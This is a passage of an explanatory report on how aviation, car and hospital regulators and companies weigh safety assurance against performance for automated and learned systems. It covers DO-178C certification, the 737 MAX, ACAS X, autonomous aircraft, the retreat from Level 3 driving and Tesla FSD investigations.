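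These percentages are a poor guide to real trains. The signals and other parts of the yard changed far more often than normal, the images came from a collection of video frames instead of a continuous journey, and the network was not very good. But the study is a useful warning about adding safeguards one at a time, since the combined system got worse even though the checker worked as intended on false reports.

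It also shows a limit of certificates for perception. A checker of this kind can confirm a signal that the network reports, but it has nothing to check if the network misses one. A designer could instead let the car proceed only with positive evidence that the way is clear, such as laser reflections from the road surface over the whole stopping distance. That would catch some missed objects, but it would also stop the car whenever rain or a dark surface made the reflections hard to measure.

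The other common reply is to use different kinds of sensor. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is behind a parked van, where neither sensor can detect anyone, the true rate is at least 100 times that. Shared failures undermined separately written programs in the same way. A second sensor also adds false alarms, so a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake needlessly more often.

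For a vehicle that has to recognise people, the guarantee therefore depends partly on a measured miss rate. That rate is still easier to establish than the safety of the whole vehicle, because pedestrians are much more common than fatal crashes. By the rule of three, a developer could support a miss rate below one in 10,000 with no misses in 30,000 separate encounters with pedestrians, but not with 30,000 frames of the same few people.

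## Aircraft makers and certification

An airline cannot put an uncertified flight computer into passenger service, however good its record. The company that designs the aircraft or its equipment has already chosen between assurance and performance by deciding what to submit to a regulator. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

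### Severity classes and failure targets

Designers start by listing what a system does and asking what would happen if it failed. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) do this for an experimental neural network that identifies a lamp from its electrical behaviour when someone plugs it in. The network could be used for ordinary cabin lighting or emergency lighting. The table lists their examples with the usual targets for airliners and the requirements of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

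| Severity | Example | Highest acceptable rate | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Network mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, which could start a fire | 1 per billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | None of the emergency lights work | 1 per 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Network takes a dead lamp for a working one | 1 per 100,000 | C | 62 |
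| Minor | Network takes a working lamp for a dead one, and a mechanic replaces it early | 1 per 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Network gets the lamp's colour wrong | None | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

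Engineers can calculate the failure rate of hardware from the known failure rates of its components. They can't do this for software, and Butler and Finelli showed why testing can't establish failure rates as low as aircraft require either. DO-178C therefore requires more work when the consequences of a failure would be worse, rather than a specific failure rate.

### What DO-178C asks for, and where proof can help

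Under DO-178C, a developer writes requirements, refines them into more detailed ones, and writes code to meet those. The developer must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must link each piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers check every step, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

Testers then measure how much of the code their tests have run. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

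Suppose the brakes should come on if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot presses the pedal or the automatic brake is on. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A:

| On the ground | Pedal pressed | Automatic brake on | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | No | Off |
| Yes | No | No | Off |
| Yes | No | Yes | On |

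The first two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, the first and third only in the pedal, and the last two only in the automatic brake. Nobody has to try the other four combinations. Most certified flight software has been through tests and reviews of this kind, which are demanding by the standards of ordinary software, but nobody has proved it correct.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, sets out how a developer can replace some tests and reviews with proofs. If a tool proves that a function meets its detailed requirements for every possible input, the developer can skip testing the function against those requirements. The developer must justify the proof's assumptions and show that the method never accepts a false statement. Without those tests, the developer can't measure their coverage, so must instead show that the requirements are complete and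 that the code does nothing beyond them. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer. Before DO-333 existed, Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380.

Neural networks fit this scheme badly. The code that runs one is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single test may execute nearly every line. The behaviour depends on the trained numbers, and the value of a given number can't be traced to a written requirement. Luettig and colleagues conclude that the existing standards don't apply directly, because the training data specify much of the behaviour and a reviewer learns little by inspecting the model.

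### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of this work depends on first assigning the right severity class. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

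Boeing classed an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption did not reproduce the sensor failure, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. Congressional investigators later reported that one Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the activation as catastrophic, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

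The software met its requirements. More testing under DO-178C would probably not have exposed the fault, and neither would a proof that the code met its specification, because both take the requirements as given. In the terms used for guaranteed safe AI, the error was in the world model, in which pilots reacted faster than they did in reality. The fault was not apparent from the service record either, as the MAX had carried passengers for about 17 months before the first crash.

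US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In the revised design, MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they show it is too high. The case is good evidence against treating a certificate as proof of safety, but much weaker evidence for accepting systems on performance alone, because Boeing's mistake was to rely on too little evidence about how pilots perform.

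### How an optimised collision-avoidance system won approval

Regulators have accepted at least one system whose decisions no engineer wrote by hand. TCAS II, which large airliners carry, instead uses rules that engineers wrote. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be, and alerts the pilots when both figures fall below thresholds that engineers chose. Engineers have patched these rules over decades. One revision improved how TCAS II reverses an instruction, after the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany exposed a weakness in how it did so.

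In 2008 the FAA began work on a successor, ACAS X. Its designers wrote a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to move and set a cost for each undesirable event: very high for a near-collision, much lower for an alert, and something in between for reversing an instruction. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculated the lowest expected cost J from every situation s:

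J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

In this equation, a is an advisory or the choice to give no advisory, c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that a leads to situation s′ one second later. The result is a large table of scores, which the system uses to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Researchers tried to verify neural-network prototypes of ACAS Xu.

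In millions of simulated encounters based on US radar recordings, ACAS X had fewer near-collisions than TCAS II and gave fewer alerts. A system with fixed thresholds can usually reduce alerts only by increasing risk, but the optimised logic in ACAS X could reduce both because it takes into account what the other aircraft will probably do. For example, US controllers often let aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically, and TCAS II may alert the crew even though both aircraft are where they should be. The size of each gain depends on the airspace and on the penalties the designers set for alerts, which they adjusted repeatedly after looking at advisories that pilots or controllers would find unacceptable.

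RTCA, a US body that writes avionics standards, published the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, ten years after the work began. The system was easier to accept than most learned systems would be. Its table doesn't change in flight, so the same inputs always give the same scores, and developers can apply DO-178C to the code that reads it in the usual way. Regulators could also compare the system with TCAS II. The evidence for the numbers in the table came mainly from simulations.

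Airlines have been slow to adopt ACAS Xa, even though it performs better than TCAS II and has an approved standard. They may use it in place of TCAS II but don't have to, and TCAS II is still the usual equipment. An airline with a working TCAS II would have to pay for the change, and much of the benefit would be fewer needless alerts from a system that seldom interrupts a flight anyway.

ACAS X is also used in uncrewed aircraft. Robert Rose, chief executive of Reliable Robotics, says in The Vertical Space's February 2026 podcast episode *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics* that standards for detecting and avoiding other traffic combine its algorithms with radar. The first version suited fast aircraft above 18,000 feet, and Reliable has worked with RTCA to adapt it to slower aircraft at lower altitudes.

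### What developers of autonomous aircraft chose

Reliable Robotics is fitting the Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine cargo aeroplane, with a system that taxis, takes off, flies and lands by itself. "We don't use AI on the airplane," Rose told the NBAA, the US business-aviation association. In the company's first months, its engineers listed the problems an autonomous aircraft has to solve and possible solutions to each. As they learned the regulations, they crossed out whatever they saw no way to certify.

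The company dropped large neural networks and camera systems that use them to interpret images. Rose told The Vertical Space that there was no precedent for showing a regulator that a company had collected its training data properly, and that academics didn't agree on how to do it. To detect other aircraft, the company chose radar, whose requirements it could work out largely from physics.

Reliable then adapted the existing standards for airliners that land themselves when the pilots can't see the runway. It modified them for a smaller aircraft, applied them roughly in reverse to take-off, and extended them to taxiing. The FAA had no standard for how closely an aircraft must follow the yellow line on a taxiway, so Reliable proposed one. Because the system has to work when a pilot could see nothing outside, much of the same evidence applies when there is no pilot on board.

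In the February 2026 interview, Rose said the company had not significantly changed direction in more than eight years. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, reports that its Caravan began autonomous flights at Albuquerque's main airport that October. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), a safety pilot was on board while another pilot supervised from California. The first approval is still 18 to 24 months away, and a pilot will still have to be in the cockpit. Flights without one are at least three years away.

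Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, made a similar choice. Its *Autonomy, explained* states that autonomy "isn't artificial intelligence or machine learning". The software follows written procedures and gives predictable outputs, and people on the ground supervise every flight. In *Certifying Autonomous Air Taxis*, Wisk's director of certification, Cindy Comer, explains that autonomy consists of hardware and software, and that the FAA already has a way to certify both. New Atlas reports that Wisk is aiming for a failure probability of one in a billion with its sixth-generation aircraft, which has now flown.

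Wisk could change its approach under a new owner. In August 2026 Archer, a rival air-taxi company, agreed to buy it. The deal has passed its antitrust review and should close by the end of the year, according to AirPro News' *Archer Aviation Clears Antitrust Review for Boeing Acquisition* (2026). Archer has its own AI model, ZEE, trained on aircraft positions, radio traffic with controllers, terrain and weather (Archer, 2026). Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026) describes combining ZEE with Wisk's autonomy software, but includes no plan for ZEE to fly Wisk's aircraft.

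Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, has taken a middle course. Its director of airworthiness told the NBAA that fixed code developed with machine learning could fly at least as safely as a person. As with ACAS X, a computer can help develop the software, which then stays fixed on the aircraft.

Daedalean, a Swiss company that has since been sold, sought approval for the learned component itself. It trained a neural network to find the runway in camera images and worked with EASA on how to assure it. Boeing did the same for an automatic taxiing system, although it also backed Wisk's air taxi, which uses hand-written software. EASA used both projects as test cases for its 2024 guidance on machine learning, but it applied the guidance to them only in part, and the exercises did not amount to certification.

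### The rules on learned components

EASA has gone further than the FAA in writing down what it expects. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it proposed a third version of its guidance, which it calls a concept paper. Neither document is binding yet.

EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September that "introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations." It also accepted that some AI systems make possible safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. These positions are compatible as long as developers can produce the required evidence of safety. If a learned system is safer but nobody can yet show it to the required standard, EASA's first principle prevents its approval and passengers lose the benefit.

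The evidence would include how the developer chose and labelled the training data, how the model performs on new data across its declared operating domain, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse. EASA wants the effort to match the risk. A design tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output, much as an unverified controller needs less scrutiny when it is backed by a verified safeguard. EASA is more doubtful about relying on people as the safeguard. It warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, a problem the 737 MAX illustrates.

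Luettig and colleagues tried an earlier version of this guidance on their lamp-recognition network. They met key objectives, but found that the guidance gave little detail on how to meet many of them. They also tried the Overarching Properties, an approach supported by the FAA. It requires a developer to argue that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. This is closer to a safety case than to the long list of objectives in DO-178C. Using this approach exposed several weaknesses in the network that could undermine the argument for its safety.

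The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules, a method that Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes as building from concrete examples. Weitering (2024) points out in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the agency's 2024 roadmap sets no dates for AI, whereas EASA's expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA concedes in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning research, that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine-learning systems. Yet the agency had no draft policy on aircraft certification open for comment on 28 September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

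Industry is working on its own standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on machine learning in aircraft, seven years after the two organisations formed a joint committee. The committee began with systems that learn from labelled examples and whose failure would have less serious consequences.

### Does certification keep safer systems out?

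Certification keeps some designs out of aircraft. Reliable's engineers rejected neural networks before building a product around them, and according to EASA's 2024 guidance, aviation's safety standards push some applicants towards AI based on written knowledge instead of learning. It is much harder to show that the rejected designs would have been safer. Reliable's radar may detect aircraft better than a camera would, and Rose says airlines now want a version for their own jets, so certification may have led Reliable to a better product.

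Supporters of learned systems point out that regulators already accept an unpredictable component, the pilot. Charlton Evans, a former military pilot who advises companies on certification, says in Autonomy Global's *AI, Data and Discipline* that "the most non-deterministic thing on airplanes today traditionally is the pilot." Wisk argues that removing pilot error makes flying inherently safer. But accident reports count pilots' errors more reliably than the failures pilots correct, which a system without a pilot also has to handle. Regulators can also examine a long record of pilots' performance, which they don't have for a new network.

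Delays are weak evidence for the claim as well. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that no electric air taxi earned FAA type certification in 2026, although several of the leading designs have a human pilot. These aircraft also have new kinds of propulsion and take off in new ways, so rules on AI can't explain the whole delay. The FAA did cause some of the delay. The Air Current reports that it postponed its policy on target safety levels for winged electric aircraft, and companies need that policy to know what to design for. Both houses of Congress have considered bills to streamline the certification process, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

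The claim is more convincing where certification takes little account of how much harm a failure could cause. Rose expected the FAA to ask less of a small cargo aircraft flying over empty country with nobody on board. But Reliable found no way to get credit for carrying only cargo or for flying a remote route, because the requirements depend mostly on the aircraft's weight. Small drones can get approval for a limited area, but the FAA hasn't extended this to large autonomous aircraft. A system that would be an acceptable risk over a desert may therefore have to meet a standard meant for flights over cities, which also keeps it from building the record that could justify wider use. Reliable did not want approval limited to particular routes, so the lack of that option affected it less than it might affect other companies.

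Daleo reports that a three-year federal pilot programme may allow some commercial services, such as regional cargo, before full certification. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) says that data from Reliable's flights and seven other projects will help the FAA finalise its rules.

The possible gain from a better system also depends on how dangerous the existing one is. Airline flying is already so safe that a better system can prevent few accidents, while a bad one could cause many. Passengers therefore lose little from a high standard of evidence. This argument is weaker for light aircraft, which crash far more often and whose owners have long wanted cheaper uncertified instruments.

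## Carmakers and the retreat from eyes-off driving

Carmakers have more choice than aircraft makers. They can sell a Level 3 car, which drives itself in limited conditions while the driver looks away, or a Level 2 car, which works in far more places as long as the driver keeps watching. Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold both, but in 2026 they dropped Level 3 from their new models and concentrated on Level 2. This is the closest thing to a market test of assurance against performance, although neither kind of system came with a proof.

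### The systems that Mercedes and BMW dropped

Germany's vehicle authority first approved Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, for speeds up to 60 km/h, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced an update raising the limit to 95 km/h in flowing traffic. The driver could legally read a newspaper or watch a film while the car drove. The price stayed at €5,950. BMW charged €6,000 for its own Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, and sold it only in Germany. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* presents it as the first such system that also worked in the dark.

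American buyers got less for their money. Dnistran writes in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that they had to order the right hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. The table compares these systems with the Level 2 systems the two companies now favour.

| System | May the driver look away? | Where it works | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, Germany (Level 3) | Yes | Motorways, in good weather | Up to 95 km/h |
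| Drive Pilot, US (Level 3) | Yes | Some highways in California and Nevada, by day, in good weather, with clear lane markings | Up to 64 km/h (40 mph) |
| Personal Pilot L3, Germany (Level 3) | Yes | Motorways with separated carriageways, day or night | Up to 60 km/h |
| BMW's motorway assistant (Level 2) | No | Motorways | Up to 130 km/h |
| Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro (Level 2) | No | Motorways and city streets | City and motorway speeds |

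Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it unveiled in January 2026. Its spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers, and that a much more useful one would follow in two or three years. BMW removed Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. According to S&P Global, BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was still too weak to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a workable business model emerged.

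In February 2025 Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced that its Level 3 system, AutoDrive, was ready for use. By August it had shelved the programme because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand, according to three people quoted in Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company cited only "limited market demand" and maintained that the technology was ready. Stellantis had never put a Level 3 car on sale, so its decision is evidence only of the demand it expected.

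Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot from its American flagship before it had the more capable Level 2 replacement to sell there. The trade magazine WardsAuto expected the replacement, a supervised city driving system, to launch in America in 2026, but Slovick (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz to Launch Hands-Free Automated Driving in 2027*, puts the launch a year later. Mercedes plans to introduce the system in Germany from the end of 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*.

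### Who is responsible for the driving

S&P Global attributes the two paths mainly to liability. The manufacturer is responsible for the driving while a Level 3 system is on, whereas the driver is responsible at Level 2. In Germany, however, the car owner's insurer normally compensates the victim at either level, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective. Manufacturers can also be held liable at Level 2. In 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a crash with its Level 2 Autopilot switched on, even though the driver had been reaching for a phone.

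European countries apply two United Nations regulations that set different requirements for the two levels. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 driving on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. The car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". When it asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before starting an emergency stop. A car covers 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h, and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The software has to handle whatever happens over that distance, because the driver may have been watching a film and not yet be ready to take over.

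This is why Level 3 hardware is expensive. Drive Pilot has two sets of steering, braking and electrical systems, so that one failure can't leave the car without control. It uses more than 35 sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Mercedes called lidar essential for Level 3. If the driver ignores every request to take over, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on.

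UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. It allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the car starts by itself, but the driver remains responsible, and the car must constantly check that the driver is paying attention. Because the car can hand back control at any moment, it has less need of backup hardware. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes's new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require duplicate steering, braking and power. Much of the extra cost of Level 3 therefore pays for protection against failures, which the customer may never notice.

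Neither regulation requires a proof, and "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" is far too loose a specification to verify a car against. Level 3 provides stronger assurance than Level 2, but that assurance comes from tests, duplicate hardware and a manufacturer with more to lose.

The law also restricts where drivers can use Level 3. Regulation 157 now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into national law first. S&P Global names only Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic as having done so. Manufacturers can introduce approved Level 2 systems much more widely.

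In the United States the gap is wider. *Dutch authorities have officially approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech* points out that American carmakers essentially certify their own vehicles. The federal government never banned hands-free driving, so Tesla could sell it while leaving responsibility with the driver. A company that wants to take responsibility has to seek certification state by state. American law therefore makes the system with the stronger assurance harder to bring to market.

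### Did buyers turn down assurance?

The BMW 7 Series gives good reason to doubt that buyers had to choose between assurance and performance and took performance. BMW Group was the first manufacturer to win approval for Level 2 and Level 3 in the same car, so its customers could have both. Those who declined Personal Pilot L3 decided that the right to look away in traffic jams was not worth €6,000.

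The companies also marketed Level 3 as a way to free up drivers' time rather than as a safety feature. BMW advertised the chance to edit emails and stream videos. A cautious buyer might have preferred Level 2 because it felt safer to keep watching the road. Level 3 sales are therefore weak evidence of how much people would pay to reduce their risk of a crash.

Price alone could explain weak demand. An American who commuted 250 days a year would have paid $10 a day for Drive Pilot. If each day included 20 minutes of slow traffic on an approved highway, in daylight and dry weather, the eyes-off time would have cost $30 an hour. Rain and dark winter evenings would have raised the hourly cost by reducing the time the system could be used.

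A shortage of lidar is a weaker explanation. Mercedes ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, which later went bankrupt. Jacobs argues in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that this effectively stopped Mercedes from expanding its Level 3 system. But BMW, which bought its lidar from Innoviz, also dropped Level 3. WardsAuto also lists lidar among the sensors of Mercedes's new Level 2 system, although Dnistran does not.

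Liability and fragmented law probably mattered more, because they kept the operating domain small. A company that is liable for every crash has good reason to start with slow traffic on simple roads, and it can't sell the system in countries that have not allowed it. The result was an expensive option that customers could seldom use, and buyers turned it down. Nobody has yet offered them manufacturer-backed driving at full motorway speed. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, which suggests that it lost confidence in the small operating domain and not in Level 3 itself.

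### How well drivers supervise

The driver is the safeguard in a Level 2 car. The arrangement resembles the F-16's runtime assurance with the roles reversed, because the software drives while the human watches and takes over when necessary. But nobody has verified the human, and people are poor at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene.

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 percent of these mistakes. The car then crashes once every million miles. A later version makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles, but the driver has learned to trust it and catches 90 percent. The car still crashes once every million miles, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

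Even paid supervisors lose concentration. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. This suggests that software and driver together may be no safer than a driver with ordinary emergency braking, though it doesn't mean that the systems are dangerous.

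More recent evidence comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the best-known Level 2 system. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos of sleeping drivers are good evidence that the monitoring can fail, but they can't establish how often it does, because people rarely film drivers who stay awake.

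Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, so the company added software to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

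In these crashes, two safeguards failed together. Glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle the driver, and a driver who relies on warnings may assume that no warning means the camera has a clear view. Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA does not report how far the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

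In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can press for a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. A separate investigation concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD. A driver could often prevent such violations by braking or steering in time.

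Individual crashes are harder to interpret. US manufacturers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Tesla's report to the regulator lists the system as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further cases.

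A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it. In a fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Parts of the public reports are blacked out, so outsiders often can't tell whether the software, the driver or neither was at fault. For a buyer comparing Level 2 with Level 3, this uncertainty is a disadvantage of sharing the driving with the system.

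### Europe's approval of Tesla's system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD after examining it for more than a year and a half. Electrek (2026) lists the evidence: 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers, 4,500 test scenarios on a track, and documents covering more than 400 requirements. Some functions went beyond Regulation 171, so Tesla also used Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, which allows exemptions for new technology. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver must always stay in control.

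According to *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026), RDW's data experts re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis, and RDW reported 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) without a relevant incident. At the US rates that RAND used, human drivers would have had about 11 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. The record is therefore encouraging about injuries, if RDW would have counted every injury as relevant, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths. It also covers the software and its drivers together, so it can't show that the software could drive safely without them.

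Tesla's own comparison has a more basic problem. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. If the FSD cars did better, the engineers may have been the reason. The FSD cars had also covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted hard braking, honking and indicator use instead. Researchers told Reuters that some of these were poor signs of danger, and Tesla concedes in its fine print that the results are not "causal estimates".

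Seven other countries had approved the system by October. Approval across the EU needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the population. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that member states may vote on 15 December. Among other questions, ETSC has asked how RDW checked that the system would be equally safe on other countries' roads, and how reliably it detects that a driver is holding something.

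Tesla's approved software could originally exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent in Europe, which would allow 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10 percent. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which is less likely to make drivers think that the car needs no supervision.

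### Why robotaxi companies accept the liability

Companies that run driverless taxis have accepted responsibility for the driving, since there is no driver on board to take it. Mercedes and BMW struggled to turn that responsibility into a product. Like the carmakers, the taxi companies have no proof that their systems are safe, and rely on validation, a safety case and, for Waymo, its crash record.

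The difference is easier to explain by business than by confidence in the technology. If a car lasts ten years, €5,950 comes to about €1.60 a day, which has to cover the lidar, the duplicate brakes and steering, and the manufacturer's liability. A taxi company saves a driver's wages for every hour the car can work. It never has to hand control to a passenger who has been watching a film. It also owns the cars, so it can choose the streets, maintain the sensors and keep the fleet off the road in a storm.

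Accepting liability without a proof is still very risky, because a deployer that relies on its record and the public's trust can lose both after one badly handled crash. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

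Tesla is now on both sides of this choice, since it leaves responsibility with the driver in the cars it sells but also runs a taxi service. NHTSA is reviewing a petition over claims that those taxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Mercedes is testing a driverless taxi based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi, so it is evidently willing to take responsibility for a car's driving when the expected income is high enough.

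### The next eyes-off cars

Other manufacturers are preparing Level 3 systems that would avoid the main weakness of the old ones. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that GM plans to offer eyes-off highway driving on an electric Cadillac in 2028, and later on its pickup trucks and other large SUVs. Some industry executives still doubt that enough buyers want eyes-off driving, and worry about the safety of passing control between car and driver.

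Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, is more optimistic. He told St. John and Householder (2026), for *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, that customers will become more willing to pay once they can take their eyes off the road, because they get some time back. Several companies are aiming to offer eyes-off driving at highway speeds and on more roads by around 2028. S&P Global still expects Level 2 to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030.

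China is moving ahead cautiously. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models, one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h. Volkswagen has since received a permit to test Level 3 cars in the city of Hefei and hopes to deliver them in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

The rules may also become less fragmented. In January 2026 a UN working group completed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case and let authorities audit how they manage safety. Countries that adopted it would no longer need a separate rule for each kind of road or manoeuvre.

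GM's system should be a fairer test of what buyers want than Drive Pilot was. The company already sells Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system for highways, so customers will be able to compare supervised and eyes-off driving at similar speeds. Price will still complicate the comparison, and so will buyers' motives, because anyone who buys the eyes-off system is paying for spare time as well as for GM's acceptance of responsibility.

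## Hospitals and clinical prediction tools

American hospitals have more freedom than airlines or carmakers. They can run much of their prediction software without a regulator having reviewed it, and many do. Some of these programs estimate which patients will get worse on the ward, and others estimate which will miss an appointment. The best-documented ones look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Because early treatment saves lives, a warning is very useful, but it adds very little once doctors already suspect sepsis.

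### What US clearance requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. A device can reach the market by three main routes:

- *510(k) clearance* is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.
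- *De Novo classification* is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. FDA reviews the evidence for the device itself, and later makers can use that device as their predicate.
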